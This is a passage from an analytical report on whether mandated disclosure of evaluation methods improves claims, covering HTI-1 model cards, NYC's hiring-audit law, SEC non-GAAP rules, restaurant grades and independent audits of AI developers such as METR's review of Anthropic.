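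From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that purchase contracts require disclosure of all 31 facts, and require it again with every update. A large hospital chain could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital would have less bargaining power and might not know what to ask for. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects that lower barriers to certification will bring in competitors and give hospitals more choice. That would be a benefit, but hospitals will have less information in a standard form for comparing the new products.

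### What the cards cost

News reports often put HTI-5's savings at $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of many requirements unrelated to AI. It is also a present value, the worth today of savings that continue forever. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million at a 7% discount rate.

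The proposal estimated that ending the model card and risk-management duties would save between $6.8 million and $58.4 million a year, or about $29,000 to $252,000 per product. The estimate is based on 232 products from 183 developers and a labour cost of $139 an hour.

The proposal's hours allow a rough breakdown of the upper estimate:

| Task | Hours per product per year | Cost across 232 products |
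|---|---|---|
| Updating the 31 facts and related information | 1,085 | $35.0 million |
| Managing the tools' risks and updating that information | 285 | $9.2 million |
| Maintaining the software features | 442 | $14.3 million |

Disclosure alone therefore cost at most about $49 million a year, counting all the software maintenance. The lower estimate assumes no hours for the first two tasks, which would be realistic only for a product with no predictive tools of its own. If the final rule kept these estimates, the two AI duties account for between 6% and 54% of its annual savings. That range is too wide to say confidently whether the cards were cheap or expensive.

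The figures are also forecasts rather than totals of what suppliers spent. The agency took most of the hours from its earlier estimates for HTI-1 and assumed that annual maintenance costs 12% of initial development. The upper estimate of 1,085 hours is about half a year's work for one employee, which seems a lot for updating documents, though a large product might contain dozens of tools.

When it introduced HTI-1, the agency predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, though that figure was the top of a speculative range. The two duties would cost up to about $584 million over the same period, so a fifth of the $3 billion would cover them. The proposal concluded that the predicted benefits were not being realised, but it had no measurement of them.

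None of these costs apply directly to a narrower duty to explain an advertised figure. A company could meet that duty with a one-page statement like the one for the summarising tool. HTI-1 was expensive mainly because it required suppliers to keep 31 facts up to date for every tool, whether or not they advertised its performance.

### A metric fixed by New York City

Local Law 144 does not leave the choice of metric to the company. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year and must publish a summary of the results. The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

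impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women. It passes 240 of the men (40%) and 120 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1. The auditor does the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

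As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the tool if it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

A prescribed metric prevents the most obvious cherry-picking, since an employer can't replace the impact ratio with a more flattering measure of fairness. But the published ratio can still describe poorly what happens to applicants. For tools that give applicants a score instead of a pass or fail, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 52% of 600 men and 47% of 400 women do so. The published ratio is 0.47 / 0.52, or about 0.90, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and these are 72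 men and 28 women, the selection rates are 12% and 7%, and the ratio for interviews is about 0.58.

Combining data can have a similar effect. In some circumstances the rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses several employers' data. Suppose a bigger company also used the first tool, and it passed 40% of 1,500 men and 40% of 1,500 women there. Pooling the two sets of results would give a ratio of about 0.95. The first employer could then publish 0.95 even though its own ratio was 0.75. Readers could discover this only if the summary gave separate figures or clearly explained where the data came from.

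An impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group. A vendor that advertised its software as "95% accurate at identifying top performers" could comply with Local Law 144 without ever explaining the 95%.

### What 391 employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for disclosures from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13 (3.3%).

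The study doesn't show that more than 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can argue that its tool is exempt.

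The employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to announce it. A missing report could mean that the employer uses no AI, has decided its tool is exempt, posted the report somewhere hard to find, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers would mean full compliance if only 18 of the employers used covered tools, but 9% compliance if 200 did.

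The reports that employers did publish were mostly favourable, with nearly all the impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may meet that standard, but an employer that gets a bad result also has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that it was exempt after all. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. If so, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are, just as leaving unfavourable clinical trials unreported makes drugs look more effective than they are.

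A small change to the law would require every large employer to post one of three statements: that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses one it considers exempt and why, or that it uses a covered tool, with a link to the audit. Each statement would take a few minutes to write. An employer that posted nothing would then be breaking the law, whereas a missing page now proves nothing. A false statement would give the city something definite to investigate. The statements would also give outsiders a list to check, as ClinicalTrials.gov did for overdue trial results.

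### Complaints from people who don't know

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely in response to complaints. Penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of violations with one tool could cost about half a million dollars, which in theory is enough to matter to most employers.

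In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Some of these might be lawful, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give, but such a large difference suggests the department's reviews weren't thorough.

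The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's general helpline to ask about such tools, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Even if operators had directed every call correctly, the department would probably not have received many complaints, because applicants learn that a tool is scoring them from the notice the law requires. If an employer doesn't post one, most applicants don't know there is anything to complain about, so the worst violations are the least likely to be reported.

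Applicants also have little use for the audits they do find. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law brought limited benefits to ordinary job seekers because the disclosures were hard to find and use. An applicant who reads that a tool's impact ratio is 0.75 still needs a job, and can't go elsewhere as easily as a diner who sees a C in a restaurant's window. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

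Some competent people have read the audits. Researchers at several universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, analysed the documents that employers published under the law in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Such readers can expose patterns, take part in lawsuits and persuade legislators, but they don't choose an employer's software. The most useful reader might be a human resources department comparing two vendors' tools before buying one, but neither study measured how often departments use the audits this way.

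### Information nobody used and information nobody supplied

The two duties appear to have failed at different stages. HTI-1 required suppliers to build the cards into their products to be certified, and 232 products met the requirement, but it is unclear whether anyone read the cards. Under Local Law 144, researchers and officials looked for the disclosures but often couldn't find them.

The difference in how often disclosures were made probably has a lot to do with who decided whether the duty applied. ONC's programme identified the certified products, and a supplier that failed to build the feature risked losing a certificate its customers needed. New York employers could decide privately that they were exempt. A legislator who wants disclosures made should therefore attach the duty to something officials can see, such as a product's certification or a published performance claim. The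 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies does this by requiring disclosure when the company advertises a metric.

On the other hand, Local Law 144 had a better check on the content, because an independent auditor had to calculate the ratios, while suppliers wrote their own HTI-1 cards. Certification could confirm that the software was able to display 31 facts, but not that a validity score was correct or its description complete. So even HTI-1's success in getting cards made supports only part of the second premise. It shows that suppliers will put something in the required fields, as they already did in voluntary model reports, but not that what they write is complete and true.

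The evidence of failure is also stronger for New York than for hospitals. The low number of postings in New York comes from a direct search by named researchers, although its legal meaning is uncertain. The claim that hospitals ignored the cards rests mainly on reports from the companies that wanted to stop writing them, so HTI-1 is not proof that professionals do not read AI disclosures.

Neither case can show whether compulsory disclosure makes claims more accurate, because nobody compared the companies' claims before and after disclosure became mandatory. For HTI-1, a researcher could have collected the figures suppliers advertised for sepsis alerts in 2024 and 2026 and checked both sets against independent hospital tests. Fewer exaggerated figures in 2026 would have been some evidence for the rule, particularly if claims about tools outside its scope had not become more accurate. Local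 Law 144 was even less suited to such a test, since its audits measure differences between groups rather than the accuracy that vendors advertise.

The end of the HTI-1 duty gives researchers another chance to study whether the cards affect suppliers' claims. After 28 December some suppliers will probably keep publishing cards because large customers demand them, and others will stop. Researchers could compare how the two groups' claims change, although suppliers with good results may be more willing to continue, which would make the cards look more effective than they are. Researchers would also need copies of the cards from before the repeal. Many are visible only inside licensed software, so hospitals would have to save them in the next three weeks.

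## Do disclosed definitions change the claims? Company accounts and product ratings

The fourth premise in the case for disclosure is that readers' reactions hurt a company enough to make it change its claims. Accounting researchers have tested this by comparing companies' figures before and after a disclosure rule. American companies have long published profit figures of their own design, and since 2003 they have had to show how each one differs from the official figure. The companies' own figures seem to have improved at first, but companies have since gone back to leaving out more of their ordinary costs, while still disclosing the omissions.

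### Profit by the company's own definition

American companies prepare their official accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also announce an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. The adjusted figure can be informative, since a company that closes a factory once in 20 years is probably more profitable than its accounts for that year show. But the company chooses which costs to leave out, much as an AI developer chooses which errors count as severe.

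After the accounting scandals of 2001, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to write rules for such figures. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) introduced Regulation G, which took effect on 28 March 2003. A company that publishes an adjusted figure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a list of the amounts that separate the two. An invented software company's reconciliation might look like this:

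| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net profit under GAAP | $20 million |
| Add back: staff pay in company shares | $25 million |
| Add back: closing an office | $12 million |
| Add back: legal settlement | $8 million |
| Subtract: tax effect of these items, at 20% | −$9 million |
| Adjusted profit | $56 million |

An investor who thinks share-based pay is an ordinary cost, because staff would otherwise want cash, can subtract it from the adjusted profit. It comes to $20 million after tax, so the adjusted profit falls from $56 million to $36 million. A definition alone, such as "profit excluding share-based pay and one-off costs", would not have allowed this calculation. Regulation G requires more than method disclosure, because the company must also publish the standard figure and the amounts excluded.

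Regulation G also bars companies from presenting an adjusted figure in a misleading way, even if the reconciliation is correct. The SEC can bring a case over a faulty reconciliation or a misleading presentation. For formal filings, the SEC added a rule against removing a cost as "non-recurring" if the company had a similar one in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within two years. The invented company could not use that label for its office closure in such a filing if it had closed a different office the year before.

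### The first few years

*The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) found modest changes in the direction the SEC wanted. Companies left out costs somewhat less often and in smaller amounts, and their published profits were a little less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. The study covered 2,138 companies from March 2000 to February 2005, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010).

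The rules also seem to have discouraged some useful figures. Companies became less willing to leave out costs that really were temporary. Share prices also responded less to the gap between profits and forecasts, which Heflin and Hsu attribute to published profits now containing more one-off items. Under a disclosure duty, an AI developer might likewise drop a fair but unusual measure because explaining it is a nuisance or makes it look suspicious.

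Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, tested whether the costs that companies left out were temporary. Leaving out a $1 cost that never recurs should predict no later costs, while leaving out one that recurs every quarter should predict $4 of costs over the next year. The study covered 104,954 quarterly results from 1998 to 2004. Before the SEC intervened, each $1 left out was associated with 55 cents of expenses over the following year, compared with 24 cents afterwards.

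The apparently large improvement is less convincing among the 2,126 companies with nearly complete data for the whole period. Their later expenses fell only from 29 cents to 22 cents, a drop that is not statistically significant. Part of the overall improvement may therefore come from changes in which companies were in the data.

Some of the worst adjusted profit figures did disappear. Kolev and colleagues found 28 companies that had often reported adjusted profits and then stopped completely. Before they stopped, each $1 they excluded from adjusted profit was associated with $1.71 of expenses over the next year. In a small sample of old press releases, the researchers could reconcile the adjusted figure with the official one for 55% of these companies, compared with 71% of similar companies. Companies whose figures were hardest to check may have been the most reluctant to comply with a requirement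 to reconcile them.

The companies that kept publishing may have found another way to make their profits look better. Kolev and colleagues split the excluded costs into "special items", such as restructuring charges, and other costs. Each $1 of other costs was associated with $1.73 of later expenses before the intervention and $1.07 after it, an improvement. Special items got worse, as each $1 was associated with 56 cents of *higher* profit over the following year before the intervention and 27 cents after it.

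Kolev and colleagues suggest that managers moved ordinary costs into special items, for example by counting normal severance pay as part of a restructuring. Investors would see the size of the restructuring charge in the reconciliation, but not whether everything in it belonged there. An AI company could do the same by publishing a strict definition of a severe error and then having its graders classify awkward cases as mild.

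The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers inferred the shift from later profits and did not see managers reclassify anything. The 2001 recession may also have changed how restructuring affected profits. The study's "after" period begins in mid-2001, almost two years before Regulation G took effect, so it includes the SEC's public warning of December 2001, the accounting scandals and an early enforcement case. In January 2002 the SEC took action against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over a misleading earnings release, and the company's shares fell by roughly 10% that day after adjusting for market movements. Executives at other companies would have noticed that even without a new rule.

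### Twenty years later

*A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) follows these figures to 2023. The use of adjusted profits dipped briefly after Regulation G and then grew until about 2015. The proportion of managers' published adjusted profits that left out recurring costs rose from 68% in 2003 to 89% in 2023. The typical amount of recurring costs left out rose from 6 cents a share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023.

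The omitted costs also became a better predictor of future costs. In 2013–2023, each $1 omitted was associated with about 64 cents less operating profit over the next year, more than twice the figure for the decade before. The 64 cents is not directly comparable with the 24 cents in the older study, which used different data and controls, but the increase between decades suggests that disclosure did not permanently fix the problem.

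SEC scrutiny seems to have had a clearer effect than the standing duty. In 2016 the SEC tightened its guidance and announced that it would write to companies with aggressive figures. The costs that companies left out of adjusted profits then became noticeably less persistent, but their persistence later returned to nearly its 2016 level. Managers also published adjusted profits less often after 2016 and have not gone back to their earlier rate.

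The adjusted figures still have some value. In the recent period, adjusted profits were 4.4 to 9.4 times as good a guide to future performance as the omitted costs, depending on the measure of performance. In *Non-GAAP Earnings*, Black, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that companies rarely change their definitions from one year to the next, and that the changes they do make generally leave investors better informed. The kind of switching common in clinical trials therefore seems unusual here, perhaps because analysts would see it in the next reconciliation.

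The adjustments still make most companies look better. *2025 Non-GAAP Adjustments Report Is Here* (2025), from the financial data company Calcbench, found that 89% of 351 companies reported a higher profit for 2024 after adjustment. On average, adjusted profits were about 30% above GAAP profits. Some of this imbalance is innocent, because accounting rules tend to make companies recognise losses sooner than gains, and a fair adjustment would remove sudden losses. This probably doesn't explain why so many companies leave out pay in shares every year.

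The SEC partly permitted this outcome. Its 2010 guidance suggested that a company could leave out some recurring costs if it reconciled the figures and did not call the costs non-recurring. A company that follows this advice is honest about its method but still advertises a flattering number. Regulation G has therefore done more to help investors correct the claims than to change them, and it helps only investors who read the table as well as the headline. Gies Business (2018), the University of Illinois business school, describes research in which non-professional investors relied too heavily on adjusted profits shown as images in tweets. AI benchmark scores circulate in much the same way.

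### Subscribers, users and views

Regulation G applies only to financial measures, so it does not cover most figures that resemble an AI error rate. A company can publish its number of subscribers, for example, without reconciling it with another figure, and usually no official count exists.

The SEC published guidance in the Federal Register (2020) on business metrics such as daily active users, sales per square foot and the number of data breaches. It expects a company that discloses such a metric to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated, say why it is useful to investors, and describe how managers use it. If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing the difference, the reason and the effect on the results, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. A general rule for AI evaluation claims would require nearly the same disclosures, but for a wider audience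 than investors.

Netflix's letter to shareholders in January 2020, nine days before the SEC approved the guidance, is a good example. Netflix had counted a household as having watched a programme if it got through 70% of a film or of one episode. In the letter, it announced that two minutes would now be enough. It also disclosed that the new count was about 35% higher on average, and that *Our Planet* had 45 million viewing households under the new method and 33 million under the old one, so readers could convert the figures. Netflix kept the more generous measure until late 2021, when it switched to hours viewed after a lot of public mockery, though it may have had other reasons.

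There is little evidence on whether companies follow the guidance. JD Supra, a legal news site, reproduces a letter in which SEC staff asked News Corporation why it discussed broadcast subscribers and unique users on earnings calls but not in the main discussion in its filings. The company agreed to add figures for comparison in future. This suggests that an official letter can get a metric into a filing, but the letter was mostly about where the figures appeared, so it is weak evidence that definitions became clearer. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Issues Guidance for Key Performance Metrics in MD&A* observes that many companies would have taken the same approach under existing rules. If so, filings from before and after 2020 might differ little even if every company complied.

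### Measuring boilerplate

A company can define its metric and still tell readers almost nothing useful. Accounting researchers have studied this problem in the "risk factors" section of annual reports, where the SEC has required companies since 2005 to describe their main risks.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity using software that recognises names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money. They divided the number of these items by the number of words. "Competition could harm our business" contains none, so it scores zero. "Our contract with Mercy Hospital, worth $4 million, ends in June 2027" contains three in twelve words, so it scores 0.25.

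Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more when companies filed reports with more specific risk sections, and that analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. They measured the size of the price movement, whether up or down, so the result suggests that investors learned something from the specific reports but doesn't show that they penalized companies for vague ones. The result is also a correlation, since a company that has just lost a big contract has more specific risks to report, and its shares might have moved anyway.

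Even the vaguer reports can be informative. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. This is some evidence that compulsory disclosure does not inevitably produce identical text.

A regulator could run the same software on thousands of AI method statements in an afternoon, but a developer could get a high score by writing that Dr Jane Smith tested version 4.2 in Dallas on 3 March 2026, without mentioning the unit of count. Some researchers instead measure boilerplate by looking for phrases that many companies share. That would be even worse for AI, because developers who all adopted the same good definition of an error would appear to use the most boilerplate. Checking for specific fields, as the STREAM reporting standard does,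 takes longer but is much harder to satisfy with irrelevant detail.

### Does anyone have to read it?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of mandated disclosure, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it usually fails because it asks too much of the people it is supposed to help. Someone choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment faces an unfamiliar decision, often lacks the background to understand the documents, and generally doesn't want to spend time on them. Each new disclosure may be reasonable by itself, but people receive so many that they ignore nearly all of them. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few voters. Simplifying the forms doesn't help much, in their view, because the decisions are complicated.

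There is good evidence that ordinary people don't read disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. The public would probably be no more likely to read a statement of how a chatbot's benchmark score was produced.

Fung, Graham and Weil also found many failures, so they disagree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider less than their books' titles suggest. But in Fung, Graham and Weil's "action cycle", sellers respond to what users do with the information, so it matters more whether the people who affect the seller's revenue read the document than whether most people do.

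The improvement in company accounts after 2003 was partial and seems not to have lasted, although conditions should have been nearly ideal for this theory. Professional analysts read the reconciliations, investors trade on the analysts' conclusions, and executives watch the share price closely, partly because it affects their pay. The theory can explain why investors found the reconciliations useful, but it predicted more change in companies' behavior than occurred. If investors can subtract pay in shares for themselves, a company loses little by continuing to leave that expense out, and it may still impress investors who don't make the adjustment.

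Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mostly about laypeople, so their argument does not directly apply to hospital purchasing teams or rival AI developers. But their point about accumulating disclosures does apply to experts. Deloitte's *Prevalence of Non-GAAP Information* cites a count in which the average number of non-GAAP measures per company filing rose from 2.35 in 1996 to 7.45 in 2016. An analyst can more easily examine two adjusted figures with care than seven. Developers may report a general-purpose AI model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, which is a good reason to require full method statements only for the few they advertise.

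### Restaurant grades reconsidered

For years the best evidence for disclosure came from the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County put in restaurant windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose after the change, that customers began to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall in admissions, so the restaurants themselves must have become cleaner.

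Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the illness result with more hospital data and records of diseases that doctors must report, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions there were already unusually high and likely to fall whatever the county did. The same method also produced a similar "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading.

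This matters because the illness figures were the main evidence that did not depend on inspectors. An inspector who knows that one more point will lose a restaurant its A may overlook a dirty shelf, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. In an earlier study of several other places, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a good score in New York was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be later.

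The reanalysis gives mixed support to both critics and supporters of disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that people ignore disclosures is not very plausible here, since a letter grade in a window takes a second to read and customers did respond to it. Fung and colleagues can still cite the grades as information that buyers used in their decisions. But there is no longer good evidence that the grades made food safer, which was their purpose. A prominent score can change what people buy and what restaurants do on inspection day without much effect on health. AI developers who train their models for a well-known benchmark are doing something similar to restaurants that prepare for inspection day.

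The Los Angeles grade also reports the result of an official inspection, whereas a method statement describes a test that the seller designed. Customers could use the grade without studying the 100-point checklist. The grades are therefore better evidence about the effects of publishing simple results than about the effects of publishing methods.

### Advisers who confess a bias

Disclosure can even make the person disclosing less honest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the advisers had to disclose it. Disclosure made the guessers discount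 the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt that anyone who had been warned was responsible for their own guess. Similarly, once an AI company has published a page stating that its error rate is per word, its marketing staff may feel free to advertise the rate more prominently.

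However, the experiment is only loosely relevant to disclosing methods, because it tested the disclosure of a motive. Guessers who learned that the adviser wanted a high number had a reason to distrust the advice, but no way to calculate how many dollars to take off. Disclosing a method lets the reader correct the figure. For example, a hospital that learns that a rate is per word can convert it to a rate per summary.

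The advisers also could not choose how they were paid. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that those who would have to disclose the conflict tended to avoid it. Their position is closer to that of an AI developer, who can usually pick a fairer metric instead of publishing an embarrassing explanation of the current one. But the result comes from a laboratory experiment with small stakes, and the record of adjusted profits suggests that companies can get used to making embarrassing disclosures.

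### What carries over to AI

Three features of the accounting rules would be worth copying: readers whose job is to examine the figures, a common baseline, and liability for false statements.

Experts can turn a long disclosure into something other people will use. Dechow, Loh and Wang (2022) looked at the items that the largest American companies left out of their profits, rated the quality of each from 1 to 5, and combined the ratings into a score for each company. They could do this only because the companies had to list the items separately. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti did similar work on AI model reports, but AI has far fewer such experts, and hardly anyone examines the error rates of hospital software for a living. Experts can also become more lenient. Ashby and colleagues found that analysts, like companies, now leave some persistent costs out of their adjusted profits, which they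 mostly did not do before 2013.

The common baseline is harder to reproduce, because AI has no equivalent of GAAP. For some benchmarks a usable one already exists. If OpenAI had been subject to a rule like Regulation G, it would have had to print GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness next to the 99.9% it advertised, and explain what separated them. For the hypothetical summarising tool, a regulator or an industry body would first have to choose the baseline. Suppose it chose the share of summaries with at least one false statement. The company could still advertise its preferred rate, but would have to publish a reconciliation:

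| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Advertised rate: severe errors per word | 3 in 300,000 words, or 1 per 100,000 |
| Divide by summaries instead of words | 3 per 1,000 summaries |
| Add the 47 milder errors | 50 per 1,000 summaries |
| Count each faulty summary only once | 40 of 1,000 summaries, or 4% |

The company could produce this table from its own counts in a few minutes. Unlike a written definition, the table also shows which choice changed the rate most. The rule would need to make companies display the 4% as prominently as the advertised rate, or people who saw only the marketing would miss it. A baseline for counting doesn't require every company to run the same test, so two companies' figures could still differ because one tested on easier records. Making them fully comparable would require a compulsory test method.

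Companies can be fined for departing from their written definitions, which gives those definitions some force. In March 2023 the SEC fined DXC Technology, an IT services company, $8 million over its adjusted profits. DXC had told investors that one of its adjustments covered the costs of mergers and similar deals. The SEC found that DXC had also included tens of millions of dollars of other expenses, the kind of shift Kolev and colleagues had suspected from the statistics. DXC settled without admitting or denying the findings. Pillsbury, a law firm, counts more than $20 million in fines for allegedly misleading adjusted figures since the start of 2023. That is a small sum for large public companies, so the fines alone probably don't explain much of their behaviour.

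But the case against DXC was fairly simple, because the SEC could compare the company's description with its books and did not have to decide what a proper adjustment would be. The maker of the summarising tool would be in the same position if it had published its definition of a severe error as "a false statement that could change treatment within 48 hours". If a regulator then found that the graders had classified wrong drug doses as mild, it could bring a case without deciding what the whole industry should count as severe. It would need to see the grading records, though, to discover the misclassification.

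## Checking the disclosed method with audits, standard tests and penalties

Nobody routinely checks AI developers' published methods against their private records, as the SEC did with DXC's accounts. A developer might run a different test from the one it describes, or accurately describe a bad test. Audits mainly address false descriptions, standard tests limit developers' freedom to choose a bad method, and penalties give developers a reason to take both seriously.

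### What an auditor needs to see

People use "audit" for at least three different jobs, and the access an auditor needs depends on which one they mean.

| Job | Access needed | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | The same version of the system, the test setup, and the original items or comparable new ones | Invented scores and unreported settings; lucky results, if the items are new | Discarded runs, and flaws in the test itself |
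| Inspecting logs | Individual outputs, graders' marks, records of every run, and staff to question | Discarded runs, excluded items and errors reclassified as mild | Anything the company deleted or never logged |
| Reviewing the written method | The documents, ideally without redactions | Missing facts, unsuitable measures and conclusions that don't follow | A false description |

Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks cheaply, but few publish the results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one party. Some reruns also require more access than customers have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An evaluator who tests a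 model without its harness may also misjudge the product customers use.

For the hypothetical summarising tool, an auditor's most useful job is probably inspecting logs. Reviewers found no false statements in 960 of the 1,000 summaries. Suppose they missed one severe error in each of 10 of those. The true count would then be 13 rather than 3, and the rate about 4.3 per 100,000 words rather than 1. An auditor who regraded a random 100 of the 960 would have about a 67% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. Regrading 300 would raise that to about 98%. This might take a few weeks of a doctor's time, and the hospital would have to permit access to patient records.

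Reviewing documents is cheaper and may still change what a company publishes. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published an updated review of part of an Anthropic risk report. That part dealt with the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report as the updated review anticipated.

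### An auditor instead of a disclosure

The Texas settlement lets Pieces Technologies hire an independent auditor instead of explaining its advertised metrics, as long as its advertising matches the auditor's findings. This option suits a company that wants to keep its methods private, and it gives hospitals some protection against invented numbers.

Auditing protects hospitals much less against true but misleading claims than against false ones. An auditor could confirm that the summarising tool makes 1 severe error per 100,000 words without objecting to the unit or to the definition of "severe". The company could then advertise the rate as "independently audited", and hospitals would probably trust it more without understanding it any better. A good auditor would object, but hospitals would have no way to tell a good auditor from a lenient one.

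Disclosure should normally be accompanied by an audit, with tests of dangerous capabilities the main exception. The company would publish a one-page statement of its method, and the auditor would check it against the company's private records. The auditor's job would also be easier to define, because checking whether the page describes what happened is a narrower task than judging whether a product is accurate.

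Requiring both would burden small companies. A regulator could reduce that burden by auditing a random sample of statements, perhaps one in twenty, so that any company might be checked but few would have to pay for an audit in any given year.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The most ambitious recent audit arrangement is between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

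According to EconoTimes, six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's terms. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

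METR had begun a large assessment before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Its main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

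METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This right is much broader than the one Anthropic described in October, but the assessment had started two months earlier, so different terms may have applied. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

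The assessment still revealed information that Anthropic's public disclosure had not. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was arguably true, but readers without the private report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

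The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when a model has reached a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

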